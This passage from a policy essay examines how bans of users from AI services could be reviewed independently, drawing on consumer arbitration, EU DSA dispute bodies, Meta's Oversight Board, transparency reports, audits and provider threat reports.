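Random assignment would achieve little if an AI company could leave the tribunal after a year of unfavourable rulings. Companies should commit to the tribunal for several years at a time, and it should not depend on any one of them for most of its income. The companies' investors should not own the tribunal either, since shared ownership was central to Minnesota's case against the Forum.

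The tribunal should publish its reasons, with the user's name and any dangerous details removed. Domain name panels name the parties, but that would be cruel to somebody wrongly accused of child exploitation. The tribunal should also publish how often each AI company wins, for each kind of accusation and each adjudicator. Public Citizen could identify the Forum's 28 busiest arbitrators only because one state required disclosure. Outsiders would also need to know about settled cases to tell whether a company wins often because adjudicators are biased or because it settles its weak cases.

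Finally, users should be able to combine claims that depend on the same question. After the wave of closures in November 2026, many ChatGPT users said that OpenAI had wrongly linked them to banned accounts. One well-funded case could establish whether the method of linking accounts was reliable, which no single subscriber could afford to investigate. Everyone affected should be told about the case and be able to take part or stay out, rights that Live Nation's customers lacked. If the method proves faulty, each account should be reviewed again rather than automatically reinstated, because some of the people it flagged will still be fraudsters.

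## Review by independent bodies

An outside reviewer is independent if the provider can't control its decisions. Providers could try to control them in four ways:

- **Funding:** cutting the reviewer's income after decisions they dislike
- **Appointment:** choosing people who are likely to agree with them
- **Evidence:** withholding records that would reveal a mistake
- **Power to bind:** ignoring decisions that nobody can enforce

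| Model | Who pays | Who chooses the decision-makers | Access to evidence | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own appeal | Provider | Provider | Full | Full |
| US consumer arbitration | Mostly the company | Often the forum, which the company's contract names | Whatever the parties exchange | Courts enforce the decision |
| Dispute settlement body under the DSA | Platform, for each case | The body, which the user selects | Whatever the platform sends | None |
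| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | The Board and its trustees, though Meta chose the first co-chairs | Whatever Meta provides | Individual posts |
| Australia's telecoms ombudsman | Phone and internet companies | The scheme's board | Can require it from the company | Binds the company if the customer accepts |
| Court | Taxpayers and the parties | The state | Can compel it | Full |

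Courts are strong on all four measures, but suing usually costs more than a subscription is worth. An ombudsman is cheaper for the user. *Banned by AI bots* (Dudley-Nicholson) reports that Australia's telecoms ombudsman and its competition regulator have both called for an independent body to settle disputes for people locked out of social media accounts. The EU already has such bodies.

### How Article 21 of the DSA works

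Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a platform's moderation decision to a dispute settlement body, an independent organisation certified by a national regulator. It covers only online platforms, so most people banned over a private chat with an AI model probably can't use it. Still, it provides the best evidence so far of how outside review of account bans works in practice.

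The user chooses the reviewing body. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a body must be financially independent of both platforms and users, have relevant expertise, and not tie its members' pay to the outcome. Certification lasts up to five years, and the regulator must revoke it if the body stops meeting these conditions.

Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. If the platform loses, it pays all the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses, but a user who loses owes the platform nothing unless they manifestly acted in bad faith. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in a highly complex case.

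The independent body's decision is not binding. Both sides must engage with the body in good faith, and the user can still go to court. A platform may refuse to take part if a dispute about the same content and grounds has already been resolved, which discourages users from trying one body after another.

By early 2026, regulators had certified nine bodies in eight countries. One of the largest, Appeals Centre Europe, began with a one-off grant from the trust that Meta set up to fund its Oversight Board, according to the centre's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025*. The centre now charges platforms a fee for each dispute. Meta can't take the grant back, and the centre's later decisions against Meta show no sign that the grant biased it in Meta's favour.

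Austrian law created the country's settlement body, which had received 1,004 applications by the end of 2025, according to RTR's *Jahresbericht 2025 außergerichtliche Streitbeilegungsstelle*.

CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, warned in *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that uneven expertise among the bodies could produce inconsistent decisions. The bodies do seem to differ in speed. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, took 50 cases to four of them for *Rights without reach* (2025). It found User Rights, a body in Berlin, fast and transparent, while cases in Malta and Austria took months. However, HateAid's cases concerned illegal posts that platforms had left up, which may be easier to judge than a ban.

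### Why the first results are not error rates

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded in 2025. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their three co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice. All five therefore have a professional interest in the system's success, though they publish figures that make it look weak.

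In disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, User Rights made 66% of its decisions without the information it needed, and it decided nearly all of those in the user's favor. When User Rights reviewed the substance of a case, it found against the platform 72.1% of the time.

Missing evidence has an even larger effect at Appeals Centre Europe. The table uses figures from its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*.

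| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Disagreed with the platform after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Decided for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre issues a *default decision* when a platform has not sent the disputed content within 30 days. Users won 88% of cases including default decisions, but 59% of the cases the centre could review.

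Suppose a platform was wrong in 300 of 1,000 disputes and sent the settlement body evidence for only 400 of them, chosen at random. The body would find against the platform in 120 of those 400, and in the other 600 by default. The body could truthfully report that users won 72% of cases, although the platform was wrong in only 30%. If the platform sent evidence only when it expected to win, even the share of reviewed cases that users won would be misleading.

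The 59% figure also depends on who complains. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech brought over a third of the reviewed cases (more than 1,000), and the centre disagreed with the platform in 68% of them. These groups look for posts that they think platforms wrongly left up. Disputes over removed posts are more like disputes over AI bans, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 52% of those. That figure is based on fewer than 600 reviewed cases, while TikTok alone takes hundreds of millions of moderation actions a year.

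#### Suspended accounts

Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and these quickly became its most common type of dispute. By the end of March 2026, users had sent more than 14,000 requests, and more than 5,000 were within its scope. Platforms supplied the content needed for a decision in fewer than 150 cases. The centre disagreed with the platform in 35% of those, so about one eligible user in 100 won a decision based on evidence. According to its earlier report, the centre had sided with more than 90% of suspended users, mostly by default.

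The centre asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension. They sometimes said they could not find it, or sent only the text of the user's profile. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases.

An AI provider could have even more trouble answering such a request, because a ban may depend on hundreds of messages or on a link between two accounts. A reviewer should ask for the file the provider based its decision on, and the provider should assemble that file before it bans anyone. A provider that can't say afterwards what evidence it relied on probably didn't examine the evidence carefully.

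Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. It would therefore probably have turned away Athenia Rodney, whose Meta accounts hackers had taken over. It would probably also have turned away the developer jungwuk, even if ChatGPT were a social network. These exclusions make the centre's work easier, but they leave out some of the people whom false accusations harm most.

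### Whether platforms comply

A ruling in a banned user's favor matters to that user only if the platform then restores the account. If a review body sided with 80% of users but the platform followed only 10% of those rulings, 8% of users would get their accounts back. If the body sided with only 40% but the platform followed 90% of those rulings, 36% would.

User Rights measures how often platforms end up treating content as it thinks they should, including cases in which it agreed with the platform's original decision. The rate was 64.9% overall, but about 90% at TikTok and 13% at Meta. Eder and colleagues also report how often complainants got what they wanted, which was 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta.

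Appeals Centre Europe has less information, because platforms don't consistently tell it what they did after its decisions. It knows of only a handful of disputes brought by the three campaign groups in which platforms followed its decisions. The DSA requires platforms to publish the share of decisions they implement, so outsiders should be able to compare the platforms' figures with the centre's.

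A non-binding decision can still help a user who is considering a lawsuit, since a well-reasoned one suggests whether they would win. But the account stays closed if the provider ignores the decision.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta launched the Oversight Board in 2019 to review its content decisions. The Board has 20 members from around the world. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations but need not follow them. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

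The Oversight Board has decided around 35 cases a year since it began taking them in 2020. At that pace, it would need more than 11,000 years to decide the appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026. The Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) says that the Board "cannot hear every appeal" and gives priority to cases that could affect many users. Supreme courts are selective too, but the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network points out that they usually sit above two levels of independent lower courts. Below the Oversight Board there is mainly Meta's own appeal process.

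#### How Meta funds the Board

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take money back after a decision it dislikes, but it can decline to pay in more. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In May 2026, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced a further payment to keep the Board running through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put the amount at $13 million.

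The Board's future after that is uncertain. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts and told members that it might stop paying after 2028. Meta may just want to save money, but the Board still has a reason to avoid annoying it, much like an arbitration forum that depends on one company's cases.

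#### The Board's first account ban

On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board published its first decision on a disabled account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta had permanently banned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban because it considered the images credible threats to shoot her.

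The Board also criticised Meta's procedure. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. It told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, and that its only restriction before a permanent ban is to stop users from broadcasting live. The Board thought a long but temporary suspension would sometimes be fairer. It wrote that rerunning the same automated process is not an effective appeal.

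More than 750 people sent comments, many of them about their own bans. Some said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. The Board could not take their cases because its rules don't let users appeal disabled accounts. Meta had chosen this case and referred it to the Board. The Board received a statement from the journalist but none from the banned user. Its conclusion may well be right, since the images are strong evidence against him, but a review without the accused person's account is a poor model for deciding disputed facts.

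The decision came 135 days after the Board selected the case. It contained principles for the industry but no formal recommendations, because the Board treated the case as a pilot.

One principle is that social media companies should share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. This could stop somebody from moving their threats to another platform, but it could also spread a false accusation. If a reviewer clears the user, companies should therefore have to tell everyone who received the information.

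### Proposals for AI companies

Some of the Board's members want AI companies to accept similar oversight. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel criticises Anthropic for publishing a long statement of how Claude should behave without giving users any rights. She wants users to have notice, explanations and a way to contest harmful outputs and unexplained refusals. She also suggests independent oversight of the company.

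Yoshino and Lemos recommend an independent body with irrevocable funding, whose members serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. It would publish its reasons and make both binding decisions and advisory recommendations, and the company would have to respond publicly to both. Their main concern is whether AI companies live up to their stated values, and they don't explain how such a body would handle thousands of disputed bans.

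The Board also has a financial interest in the idea, because it may soon need other funding. In July 2026 it published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, a study of political censorship by AI models. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board. AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, quoting earlier reporting by Engadget, wrote that some AI companies had privately signalled openness to this, but that Meta had so far declined to allow it.

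Another proposal, which The Living Library reposted, would have AI companies set up an internal court to interpret ambiguous rules for their models. The court might make the models more consistent, but it would belong to the company and would not review bans.

### What a reviewer of AI bans would need

None of these proposals sets out how to review AI bans. The history of arbitration suggests funding an independent review body through an annual levy on AI companies and assigning its cases to randomly selected reviewers. The body would also need rules on which bans qualify for review, how reviewers handle dangerous or private material, and how quickly they must decide.

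#### Which bans should qualify

The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* recommends human review and time-limited appeals for permanent bans of "established, human-administered accounts". This would exclude most fakes created in bulk. An outside reviewer could similarly accept a case if:

- the account was at least three months old or belonged to a verified business
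- the provider banned it permanently, or suspended it for more than two weeks
- the provider rejected an appeal or failed to answer one within two weeks
- the user proved their identity

People accused of child exploitation should qualify for independent review even if their account is new, because the accusation could do lasting harm. The identity check would deter some honest users who don't want to hand over a passport, but without it a fraud ring could bring 500 disputes under 500 invented names.

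These limits would make outside review affordable. In the first half of 2026, about 356,000 appeals to Anthropic did not end in a reversal. Spending two hours on each, at $100 an hour, would cost about $71 million. If only 5% of those users qualified for a review and asked for one, the 17,800 cases would cost about $3.6 million and keep about 36 people busy for six months.

Asking the provider to reconsider before a case is reviewed takes little effort and could reduce the work further. User Rights does this by first sending the user's explanation to the platform. Platforms changed their decision at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Some may have given in because restoring a post was easier than defending its removal. An AI provider should therefore record why it reversed a decision, so that it doesn't reinstate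 a fraudster merely to close the case.

#### Dangerous evidence

A file about weapons could contain technical instructions or a working method for bypassing the model's safeguards. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and an attacker might try to bribe a reviewer.

The provider can reduce this risk by having reviewers read the file on its own secure system, which prevents copying and logs what they open. It can also hide the most dangerous details. To decide whether a biologist had a legitimate purpose, a reviewer needs to know what the biologist asked and where they work, but rarely needs the full laboratory method in the model's answer. A few specialists who have passed background checks could handle the cases where those details matter.

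Governments already vet people for secret work, but a review body that relied on this vetting would depend on governments as well, because a government could remove an inconvenient reviewer by withdrawing their clearance. Just Security argues that oversight of AI should be independent of both companies and governments. The body could stay independent in most of its work by requiring government clearance only for the few files that contain state secrets.

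An outside reviewer may have no legal right to possess or view child abuse imagery. Reviewers can often decide a case without seeing the image, for example by checking whether a stranger had logged in to the account or whether a moderation bot's instructions had triggered the filter. If the case depends on what an image shows, the law would have to authorise someone to look at it.

#### Private chats

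Users may not want another organisation to read their conversations, even to clear their name. The reviewer, like the provider's own investigators, should start with the flagged exchange and ask the user before opening other chats. It should delete its copies when the case is over.

A provider could use privacy as an excuse to withhold disputed content from an outside reviewer. According to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, YouTube at first gave Appeals Centre Europe no content, saying the centre lacked the privacy safeguards required for sharing users' data. YouTube began to send material after the two signed a data-sharing agreement. An AI provider and an outside reviewer should agree on these terms before the first dispute, so that users don't have to wait while they negotiate.

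#### A fast track for firms

Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average. A firm that loses $5,000 a day without access to its AI model would lose $325,000 in that time.

A duty reviewer could instead decide within one working day whether the firm can safely have access while the full review continues. The reviewer would only need to decide whether the evidence pointed to one employee or to the firm itself, not whether the accusation was true. Since almost every firm would claim to be in a hurry, the reviewer could charge $1,000 for the fast track and refund it if the firm won.

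#### Whether attackers could learn from the process

A criminal might bring a dispute to find out how the provider caught them. The reviewer can prevent much of this by examining the detection method without showing it to the user. The user would see only the rule, the date and the alleged conduct, which a fair notice should already have contained.

Published decisions create a different risk, because they teach people which explanations succeed. If reviewers reinstate a security tester who produces a letter from a client, criminals will start forging letters, but a reviewer can check a letter by calling the client. Contacting someone outside the account is harder for a fraudster to get around than another reading of the same messages, and more useful to an innocent user.

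#### What should bind the provider

Reviewers will make mistakes. Suppose that 10% of the 17,800 users are innocent, and that reviewers reinstate 80% of the innocent users and 3% of the guilty ones. They would reinstate 1,424 innocent users and 481 guilty ones. That may be a good result when the users are accused of reselling subscriptions, but not when they are accused of building biological weapons.

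If the reviewer rejects an accusation, the provider should therefore be required to withdraw it and restore ordinary access, including access to saved work. In weapons cases, the provider could still refuse dangerous requests.

The same caution applies when a provider fails to send its evidence. On social media, a binding default decision would usually restore a post or an account. But automatically restoring full access to a suspected weapons maker because the provider missed a deadline could endanger other people. In these cases, the provider should instead pay a daily penalty until it hands over the file, and the penalty should be high enough that withholding the file costs more than sending it.

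## Public reporting and outside audit

An outside reviewer who clears a banned user may never learn that the same mistake has affected thousands of other people. Suppose a fraud classifier wrongly flags people who write in Portuguese three times as often as people who write in English. Each appeal would concern one user's messages, so no reviewer would have a reason to compare languages. A table of bans and reversals by language would probably expose the problem.

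Published enforcement statistics let regulators, journalists and customers see patterns that no single case reveals. For example, a firm choosing between two AI models might want to know how often each provider suspends whole organisations, and for how long. Statistics can't give a person the facts they need to answer an accusation, which is the purpose of a notice.

### From government requests to the Santa Clara Principles

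The first transparency reports counted government requests. Google began publishing the number of requests it received for user data and content removal in 2010, and many other companies followed after Edward Snowden exposed US mass surveillance in 2013. Campaigners encouraged this with rankings, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Who Has Your Back?* and an index that Ranking Digital Rights launched in 2015. But counts of government requests leave out most of the actions companies take against users, because companies take them under their own rules.

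In 2018 a small group of academics, lawyers and activists wrote the Santa Clara Principles to fill this gap, and 14 organisations published a revised version in 2021. The principles apply to suspended accounts as well as removed posts, and have three main parts:

- Numbers: companies should publish how many accounts they suspend, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed, by country and by the rule broken. They should also count the accounts they restore without an appeal.
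- Notice: users should learn which content broke which clause, how the company detected it and whether a government was involved.
- Appeal: a person who was not involved in the first decision should review it, consider any new information and explain the result.

Some of the details would have helped people banned from AI services. OpenAI's software fault of June 2026 would have shown up in a count of accounts restored without an appeal. Notices must also stay accessible after a suspension, which would have let the developer jungwuk check whether the earlier warning existed.

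Twelve major companies, including Apple, Google and Facebook, endorsed the original Santa Clara Principles. According to the Principles' *Toolkit for Social Media Companies*, very few fully met the demands. This isn't surprising, since a company could get good publicity by endorsing the principles and nobody could penalise it for ignoring them.

### What the DSA requires companies to publish

The EU made much of this compulsory. The DSA's reporting duties grow with the size and type of the service.

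| Service | What it must publish | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary services, except small firms | Moderation decisions, complaints, use of automation and its likely error rate | Yearly |
| Online platforms | Also outside disputes, plus every statement of reasons, which goes into a public database | Yearly for the report, "without undue delay" for the database |
| Very large online platforms | Also users in each country, numbers of moderators, and the accuracy of automation in each EU language | Every six months |

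The database holds a separate record for each decision, which gives the ground for it and whether software was involved, but no personal data. Only online platforms have to submit records, so a ban over a private ChatGPT conversation is probably not recorded there. OpenAI will still have to report twice a year now that ChatGPT is a designated search engine.

Since July 2025, companies have had to use common templates for their reports. This should make the reports easier to compare, but the templates suit social media better than AI services. For example, OpenAI records warnings as suspensions, perhaps because it found no better category.

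### When a company's own figures disagree

In May 2026, Trujillo and colleagues tested whether the new templates had made the reports reliable. They collected all 630 million statements of reasons that eight social media platforms had sent to the database for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the platforms' reports for the same months. Both sources should describe the same decisions. The table shows how many actions some of the platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions.

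| Platform | In its report | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

Facebook's and Pinterest's reports roughly match their database entries, but YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it entered in the database. Mislabelling explains some of the gaps. Snapchat's report lists 2,961 actions that began with someone's notice of illegal content, while 1.76 million of its database entries are labelled that way. But even if Snapchat mislabelled all of those, the database would contain only about 2.4 million of its actions, while its report lists nearly 20 million.

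The sources also disagree about automation, which matters to users who want to know whether a person reviewed their case. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, although it had supposedly dealt with almost all of that content the day it was posted. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible.

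The researchers also graded each platform's data from 1 to 5. X scored 4.67 for its report and 1 for its database entries, and they suspect that separate teams prepare the two. Unlike the mismatched totals, the grades depend partly on judgement.

A mismatch proves that at least one figure is wrong or that the company counted different things. A match proves much less, because Facebook could copy the same mistake into both places, or count its decisions perfectly and still make many bad ones. This check was possible only because the law made platforms publish the same information twice. Anthropic's worldwide ban total has no second public source, so outsiders have to trust it.

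Even simple counts can be wrong. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The DSA duties that apply to a company depend on its user numbers, and Anthropic's exemption from the strictest duties is based on its own estimate of those numbers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The two companies report quite different things.

| Figure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
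|---|---|---|
| Bans, appeals and reversals worldwide | Totals | None on its main transparency page |
| Enforcement by rule and detection method | EU tables for some features of Claude.ai | EU tables for ChatGPT, GPTs, search, Sora and its developer forum |
| Government requests for data | Half-yearly reports | Half-yearly counts by type of request |
| Child safety reports | Total, divided by detection method | Total reports and pieces of content |
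| Police referrals over feared violence | None on its transparency page | "Over 200" for one quarter |

OpenAI is most open about government requests for user data. For the second half of 2025, it published how many requests of each type it received, how many led it to disclose data, and how many accounts were affected. Requests are rising quickly. According to OpenAI, those for information other than the content of chats rose from 224 to 620 in the next half-year. OpenAI gives no comparable worldwide figures for the people it bans.

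Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) usefully divides the company's child safety reports by detection method. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Hash matches are stronger evidence, so a reader worried about false accusations can concentrate on the 13% from the classifier. (The published categories add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.) Anthropic can probably divide its bans by detection method too.

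OpenAI made about eight times as many child safety reports as Anthropic in those six months, but it didn't necessarily find eight times as many offenders. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image, and it counts follow-up reports too.

The EU tables are also hard to compare. OpenAI's cover all of 2025, while Anthropic's cover only eight months. OpenAI's response times can also mislead, because for some broad categories it publishes the median of the subcategories' medians without weighting them by volume. If 9,800 cases in one subcategory typically took 100 hours, and 100 cases in each of two others took one hour, the published figure would be one hour.

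Google files DSA reports for YouTube, Meta for Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft for LinkedIn, and X for its own platform. Those reports cover actions on social media, so they can't show how often people lose access to Gemini, Meta AI, Copilot or Grok.

#### OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report

OpenAI has promised a report every six months on violence prevention and other safety issues. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo points out that the company has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" without listing any figures it will include. It has not committed to publishing the number of bans, referrals by country or error rates.

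OpenAI should choose which figures to publish before it knows the results, and include the same ones in every report. Otherwise it could publish the number of referrals when that looks impressive and leave out wrongful bans when they rise. It could still add new figures or correct old ones, as long as it explained the change.

### A model table for enforcement

A useful report could give the public most of what it needs in one table. The table below uses invented figures for a provider that banned 1,165,000 accounts in six months.

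| Rule | Bans | Flagged by software | Checked by a person before the ban | Appeals reversed / upheld / undecided | Median days to decide an appeal | Organisations suspended | Wrong in random re-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts and payment fraud | 1,000,000 | 99% | 2% | 1,000 / 18,500 / 500 | 1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Unsupported location | 150,000 | 98% | 5% | 1,200 / 10,500 / 300 | 3 | 150 | 2% |
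| Hacking | 10,000 | 90% | 60% | 600 / 1,000 / 400 | 12 | 90 | 15% |
| Child exploitation | 5,000 | 95% | 100% | 25 / 375 / 100 | 20 | 10 | 3% |

Each column answers a different question:

- Bans by rule: what do people lose their accounts for?
- Flagged by software: how much does enforcement depend on classifiers?
- Checked by a person: when the provider says that people review its decisions, which decisions does it mean?
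- Appeals by outcome: is an appeal worth making, and how many users are still waiting?
- Median days: how long does a wrongly banned user typically stay locked out?
- Organisations suspended: how often do people lose access because of a colleague or employer?
- Random re-review: how many bans are wrong, including those that nobody appealed?

About 0.8% of all these bans are wrong, but the table would show a security researcher that 15% of hacking bans are wrong and that one hacking appeal in five is still undecided. The re-review suggests that about 150 bans for child exploitation were wrong, and appeals corrected at most 25 of them. A provider that published only totals would hide both problems, perhaps even from its own managers.

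### How published numbers can backfire

Companies tend to improve the numbers people judge them by, and the easiest way to do that is often not what the public wanted. Suppose 200 of 1,000 appeals come from innocent users. A provider that reverses 150 bans has an overturn rate of 15%, while one that reverses only 50 has a rate of 5% and looks more accurate. If readers cared mostly about speed, a provider could improve its numbers by rejecting appeals within minutes.

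A provider could also lower its error rate by banning more accounts that are obviously fake. If 10,000 of a million bans are wrong, the wrongful share is 1%. Banning another million obvious fakes would halve that share without helping any of the 10,000 people wrongly banned. Publishing the results for each rule makes this much harder. Re-reviewing a random sample of bans also helps, because the provider can't improve the result by rejecting more appeals. The provider should also publish how many of the flags it cleared turned out to be real misuse. Otherwise, it could look better by letting dangerous users stay.

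The figures could expose individual users. If a report showed that one organisation in Luxembourg was suspended over weapons work, its competitors might guess which one. Providers usually can't solve this just by hiding the small number, because readers can subtract the visible rows from the total. If the total is 57 and the other rows add up to 54, the hidden number is three. Rounding the totals, or combining the rows for small countries, gives better protection.

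Attackers could learn something too, for example that a provider finds hardly any fraud through human investigation. But they would learn little from broad categories such as "software" and "user report" published several months late, which would not reveal any classifier's threshold.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest providers. OpenAI and Anthropic have already had to sort some of their EU enforcement by rule and detection method, so doing the same worldwide would mostly mean applying those labels to more cases. Re-reviewing a random sample would take more work, but only about six months of one person's time. Small companies could start with totals and add detail as they grow, much as the Santa Clara Principles suggest.

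### What an outside audit adds

A provider's public report could be complete and still contain wrong numbers. An auditor with access to the provider's systems can check whether it counted its bans correctly, made good decisions and followed its own procedures.

The auditor could check the published total of bans by starting with the emails that tell users they have lost access. If 500 randomly chosen emails each match a ban in that total, the auditor can be 95% confident that the total leaves out fewer than about 0.6% of bans announced by email. Starting from the provider's own list of bans would be easier but would miss any that never got onto the list.

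Outsiders could test a provider's decisions by deciding a random sample of cases again. An auditor could also test the procedure by comparing the provider's description of it with the logs. For example, after the account closures of November 2026, a customer said OpenAI had rejected a detailed appeal in about a minute. An auditor should be able to tell from the logs whether a person opened that appeal.

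#### Who could do it

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines, which will include ChatGPT, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor also can't sell the company related services for a year before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. But the company normally chooses its auditor, and an auditor that hopes to keep a client for ten years has a reason to be lenient. The arbitration companies that relied on repeat business had the same problem. A regulator could reduce it by assigning auditors.

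These audits check whether a company obeys the DSA, not whether it banned the right people. If the law gives no right of appeal to users banned over private chats, an auditor may have no duty to examine how OpenAI handled their appeals. OpenAI could still ask the auditor to review those appeals.

Under Article 40, academic researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data from the largest services to study systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They could investigate questions that no audit checklist includes, such as whether bans fall unusually often on people who write in a second language. But Trujillo and colleagues note that researchers have faced substantial barriers to using this right. Access would be even harder because chats are private, so a provider might let researchers run their analysis on its own systems and take away only the totals.

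Neither duty applies to Anthropic while Claude stays below the threshold for the largest services. Anthropic could still commission an audit voluntarily, which the Santa Clara Principles encourage. The audit would be worth little unless the agreement let the auditor publish its findings even if Anthropic disliked them.

### Threat reports and the people they name

AI providers also publish threat reports, which describe how particular groups misused their models. These reports help other companies find the same groups, and they warn the public about new scams. But a provider can accuse identifiable people or organisations in a report without giving them a hearing.

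OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) named the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI had banned a group of accounts that it thought very likely came from Russia. Their users asked ChatGPT in Russian for posts promoting the institute, and told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI also found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere.

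The institute rejected the allegations when the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported them. It told *The Jerusalem Post* that it publishes original research and credits authors for the works in its library. But *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, supports part of OpenAI's account. The institute's website listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

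Anyone can compare the copied articles with the originals, but the claim that users in Russia wrote the posts depends on OpenAI's logs, which outsiders can't inspect. Some real people in Israel seemed to have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia. Those people may have known nothing about the operation, yet readers could easily assume that they did. OpenAI's post included no response from the institute.

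A provider may also have a stake in the subject of its reports. In June 2026, OpenAI described accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. A second group was linked to a network that was probably also targeting OpenAI. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the campaigns did not appear to have worked. OpenAI called the debate legitimate and may well have been right about the accounts. But its business needs data centres, and a report like this could make genuine local opponents look like foreign agents.

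Publishing an accusation can do more lasting harm than a ban, so providers should name a person or organisation only on clear and convincing evidence, and only if the name helps others protect themselves. A code name is often enough, such as "Data Center Bandwagon", which OpenAI used for the electricity campaign. When a name is necessary, the provider should normally give the accused a few days to respond and publish the reply with the accusation. The group can do little more harm with its accounts during this time, because the provider has usually closed them by then. If the campaign targets the provider, an outside expert should check the private evidence before publication.
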